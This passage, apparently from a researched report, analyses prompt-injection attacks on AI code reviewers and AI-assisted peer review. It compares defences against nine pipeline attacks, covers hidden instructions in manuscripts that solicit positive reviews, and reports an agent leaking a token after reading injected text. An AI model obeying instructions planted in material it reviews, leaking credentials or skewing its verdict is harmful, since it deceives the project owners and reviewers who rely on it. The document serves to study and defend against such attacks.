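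They then tested defences against nine attacks. Four were meant to steal credentials, four to produce a wrong verdict, and one to run up the owner's AI bill.

| Defence | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Leave no access token in the working folder | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 4 | 5 |
| Remove text files of the type used for instructions | 4 | 3 |
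| Review only trusted contributors' changes | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Combine the token, command and file defences | 4 | 2 |
| Combine those three and review only trusted contributors | 3 | 0 |

With only five ordinary reviews, the results give just a rough idea of what each defence costs.

### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for positive reviews. Most of the papers were in computer science. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the instructions were in white text or a tiny font, which a person would probably miss but a program could still read.

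The papers were preprints that hadn't been formally peer reviewed, so the discovery showed that authors had tried to manipulate reviews, but not that they had succeeded. ICML then found a handful of cases among the papers it had accepted for 2025. ICML explains in *Publication Ethics* that it let the acceptances stand because the conference was about a week away. It doesn't report whether the hidden text influenced any review.

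Conferences have since made rules against the practice:

- ICML declared it misconduct in 2025, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use AI. It compared the authors to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one.
- ICLR treated it as attempted collusion in its 2026 policy. If the hidden text produces a positive AI-written review, both the author and the reviewer are responsible.
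- ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, which sets out its 2026 rules, allows the conference to reject all of an author's submissions, even if that author didn't know about the hidden text.

The last rule gives co-authors a reason to check the final file, but it may also punish people for something a colleague did without telling them.

ICML itself used hidden prompts to enforce its AI ban in 2026, and they caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, according to Agarwal and colleagues. But reviewers can mistake these prompts for an attack. One reviewer for NeurIPS, another AI conference that used this method, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

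### Treating submitted text as untrusted

The simplest defence is to block submissions that contain suspicious phrases. David C warns against relying on this, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Marking the submitted material as data takes little effort and makes attacks harder, but the model can still mistake it for instructions.

A pipeline can do more by controlling which files the model treats as instructions. Removing text files from the submission left only three of the nine attacks working, but it also lost one ordinary review and deprived the agent of any useful guidance in those files. A project could instead load its instructions from the version its owners had already approved. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test that option, and it wouldn't help if the owners had approved a malicious file earlier.

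Choosing a particular model doesn't ensure this separation. When Isbarov and colleagues put the same attack in a change's description, Anthropic's agent leaked a token in all five runs on the Hugging Face platform but in none on GitHub or GitLab. They suspect that the Hugging Face setup gave the description as much authority as the owners' instructions, but didn't confirm this.

Reviewing only trusted contributors' changes stopped all nine attacks, because all nine came from outsiders. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar default for its agent workflows, which ignore pull requests from forks unless the repository's owner allows them. The restriction suits a company whose staff write all its code. A public project would lose automatic review of the submissions it has most reason to check, and a conference can't review only authors it already trusts.

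Conferences could instead look for text that people can't see. The NeurIPS reviewer noticed the hidden instructions because he sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can reveal hidden text. A program could compare the text it extracts from a file with what appears on the page. That should catch white or tiny text with little effort, but not a visible passage written to influence a model.

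### Read-only access

David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can usually read a public project and propose a change but can't merge it, so an AI reviewer reading that stranger's code shouldn't be able to merge it either.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that can read the repository but must put anything it wants to write in a queue. After the agent stops, ordinary software checks the queue against the kinds of action the owner allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a separate check, before anything takes effect, for signs of prompt injection and malicious code.

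GitHub's design should prevent a manipulated agent from changing code directly or flooding a project with comments. The drawbacks are that owners have to decide in advance what the agent may write, and its changes take effect only after it has finished. GitHub gives no figures for how many attacks the design stops.

The pipeline experiment shows why read-only access isn't enough. Preventing the agent from merging code didn't stop any of the nine attacks from achieving its original aim, though it did keep code from being merged automatically after a bad verdict. The agent could still mislead the person reading its review or reveal a credential in a comment. Similarly, a read-only key at CodeRabbit would have kept an intruder from altering customers' code, but not from copying it.

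### Keeping secrets out of the review environment

The best-supported measure, which also takes the least effort, is a one-line setting that stops the pipeline from leaving its access token in the working folder, where an AI reviewer could read and leak it. The setting blocked three of the four theft attacks without affecting any ordinary review. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the same GitHub component to fetch code, with or without an AI agent.

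The fourth attack stole the key that the agent used to connect to its AI provider. Restricting which commands the agent could run blocked all four thefts, but one ordinary review failed because it needed the restricted commands.

GitHub's design keeps the provider's key in a separate program that passes the agent's requests to the AI model, so the agent never sees the key. A firewall also limits the addresses the agent can contact.

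Amiet recommends similar isolation for the ordinary tools that run alongside an AI reviewer, since preventing every one of them from executing submitted code seems hopeless. CodeRabbit already had a sandbox, but a single tool running outside it exposed the company's secrets. Automatic enforcement of sandboxing, which CodeRabbit added afterwards, is therefore an important part of the defence.

Isolation makes the agent less useful, as GitHub acknowledges, because coding agents need compilers and many other programs to do their work. GitHub therefore lets the agent read most of the machine's files but not change them, and hides selected folders.

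Teams should test isolation in the pipeline they use. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with predictions from three simulated environments. Of 14 attacks that worked in real pipelines, the best simulator predicted four and the other two predicted none. The simulators didn't reproduce details such as the credentials left on real machines.

An attacker can run up the AI bill of even a fully isolated reviewer. In one such attack, a run cost the owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, while the attacker paid nothing. GitHub offers a spending limit for each run, which can cap the loss but may also cut off a long, legitimate review.

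Keeping secrets away from the agent does not stop an attacker from manipulating its verdict. All four attacks on the verdict still worked when the researchers removed the token, and again when they restricted the agent's commands.

### Separate checks that don't share inputs

A second AI reviewer may not help if it reads the same submission, because one injected instruction could mislead both. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to fail together.

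A different model may resist the attack better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted instruction-file attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an attacker can write text aimed at several models, so a check that doesn't interpret the submission's text as language is safer.

Injected text might also have swayed an AI system judging the results of Isbarov and colleagues' own experiment. Where they could, they instead used a simple program that the wording of a submission couldn't influence. It checked facts on GitHub, such as whether the agent had posted a particular token or merged a change.

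This approach is limited because no simple program could tell whether an AI reviewer had failed to mention a security flaw. For attacks aimed at causing that omission, the researchers used an AI judge and then read every reported verdict themselves. A software team has the same difficulty. Its tests can catch a broken calculation regardless of what the AI reviewer concluded, but only if someone has written one that covers it. The main burden is writing and maintaining those tests.

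Even a check that doesn't use AI can depend on material the attacker supplied. RuboCop, the program at the centre of the CodeRabbit vulnerability, read its settings from the submission. A team should therefore take its tests and settings from the approved version of the project. It should also not show the second checker the AI reviewer's conclusions, since false assurances misled the AI reviewers in Liu and Gao's experiment.

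The evidence for this defence is mostly indirect. The pipeline study shows that some checks can ignore injected text, but it didn't measure how many wrong verdicts a separate set of tests would catch.

### Human approval for consequential actions

GitHub lets projects require a maintainer's approval before a pipeline, including one that runs an AI reviewer, starts on an outsider's submission. Withholding approval stops every attack in the pipeline study, including the one on the AI bill. But once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. The maintainer therefore has to inspect the submission first, which takes some of the time that automatic review was supposed to save.

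Requiring a person's approval after the review can stop a wrong verdict from taking effect, as long as that person examines the work and not just the AI reviewer's summary. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports that the security organisation OWASP recommends human approval for high-risk actions. Since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, approval is best reserved for a few decisions, such as merging an outsider's code or publishing a release.

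The AI conference AAAI kept its AI reviewer in an advisory role for its 2026 meeting. It gave an official AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that these reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Each paper also had at least two human reviews at that stage, and people made the decisions.

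Among committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. An AI review might therefore have had little influence on most of them, whether it was manipulated or useful, but the survey didn't test prompt injection. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar per paper but didn't replace any human reviewers, so the conference still needed a committee of more than 28,000 people.

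ICML allowed limited AI use for some of its 2026 reviews. Reviewers could use AI to understand a paper and polish their writing, but they couldn't ask it to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A request for praise hidden in a paper is less likely to affect a review when the reviewer forms the judgement without AI. But the reviewer also loses the AI's help in finding faults, and ICML has to rely largely on people following the rule.

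David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after these precautions. A payment company, for example, could let an AI reviewer comment on a stranger's code, but it shouldn't deploy that code on the AI's approval alone.
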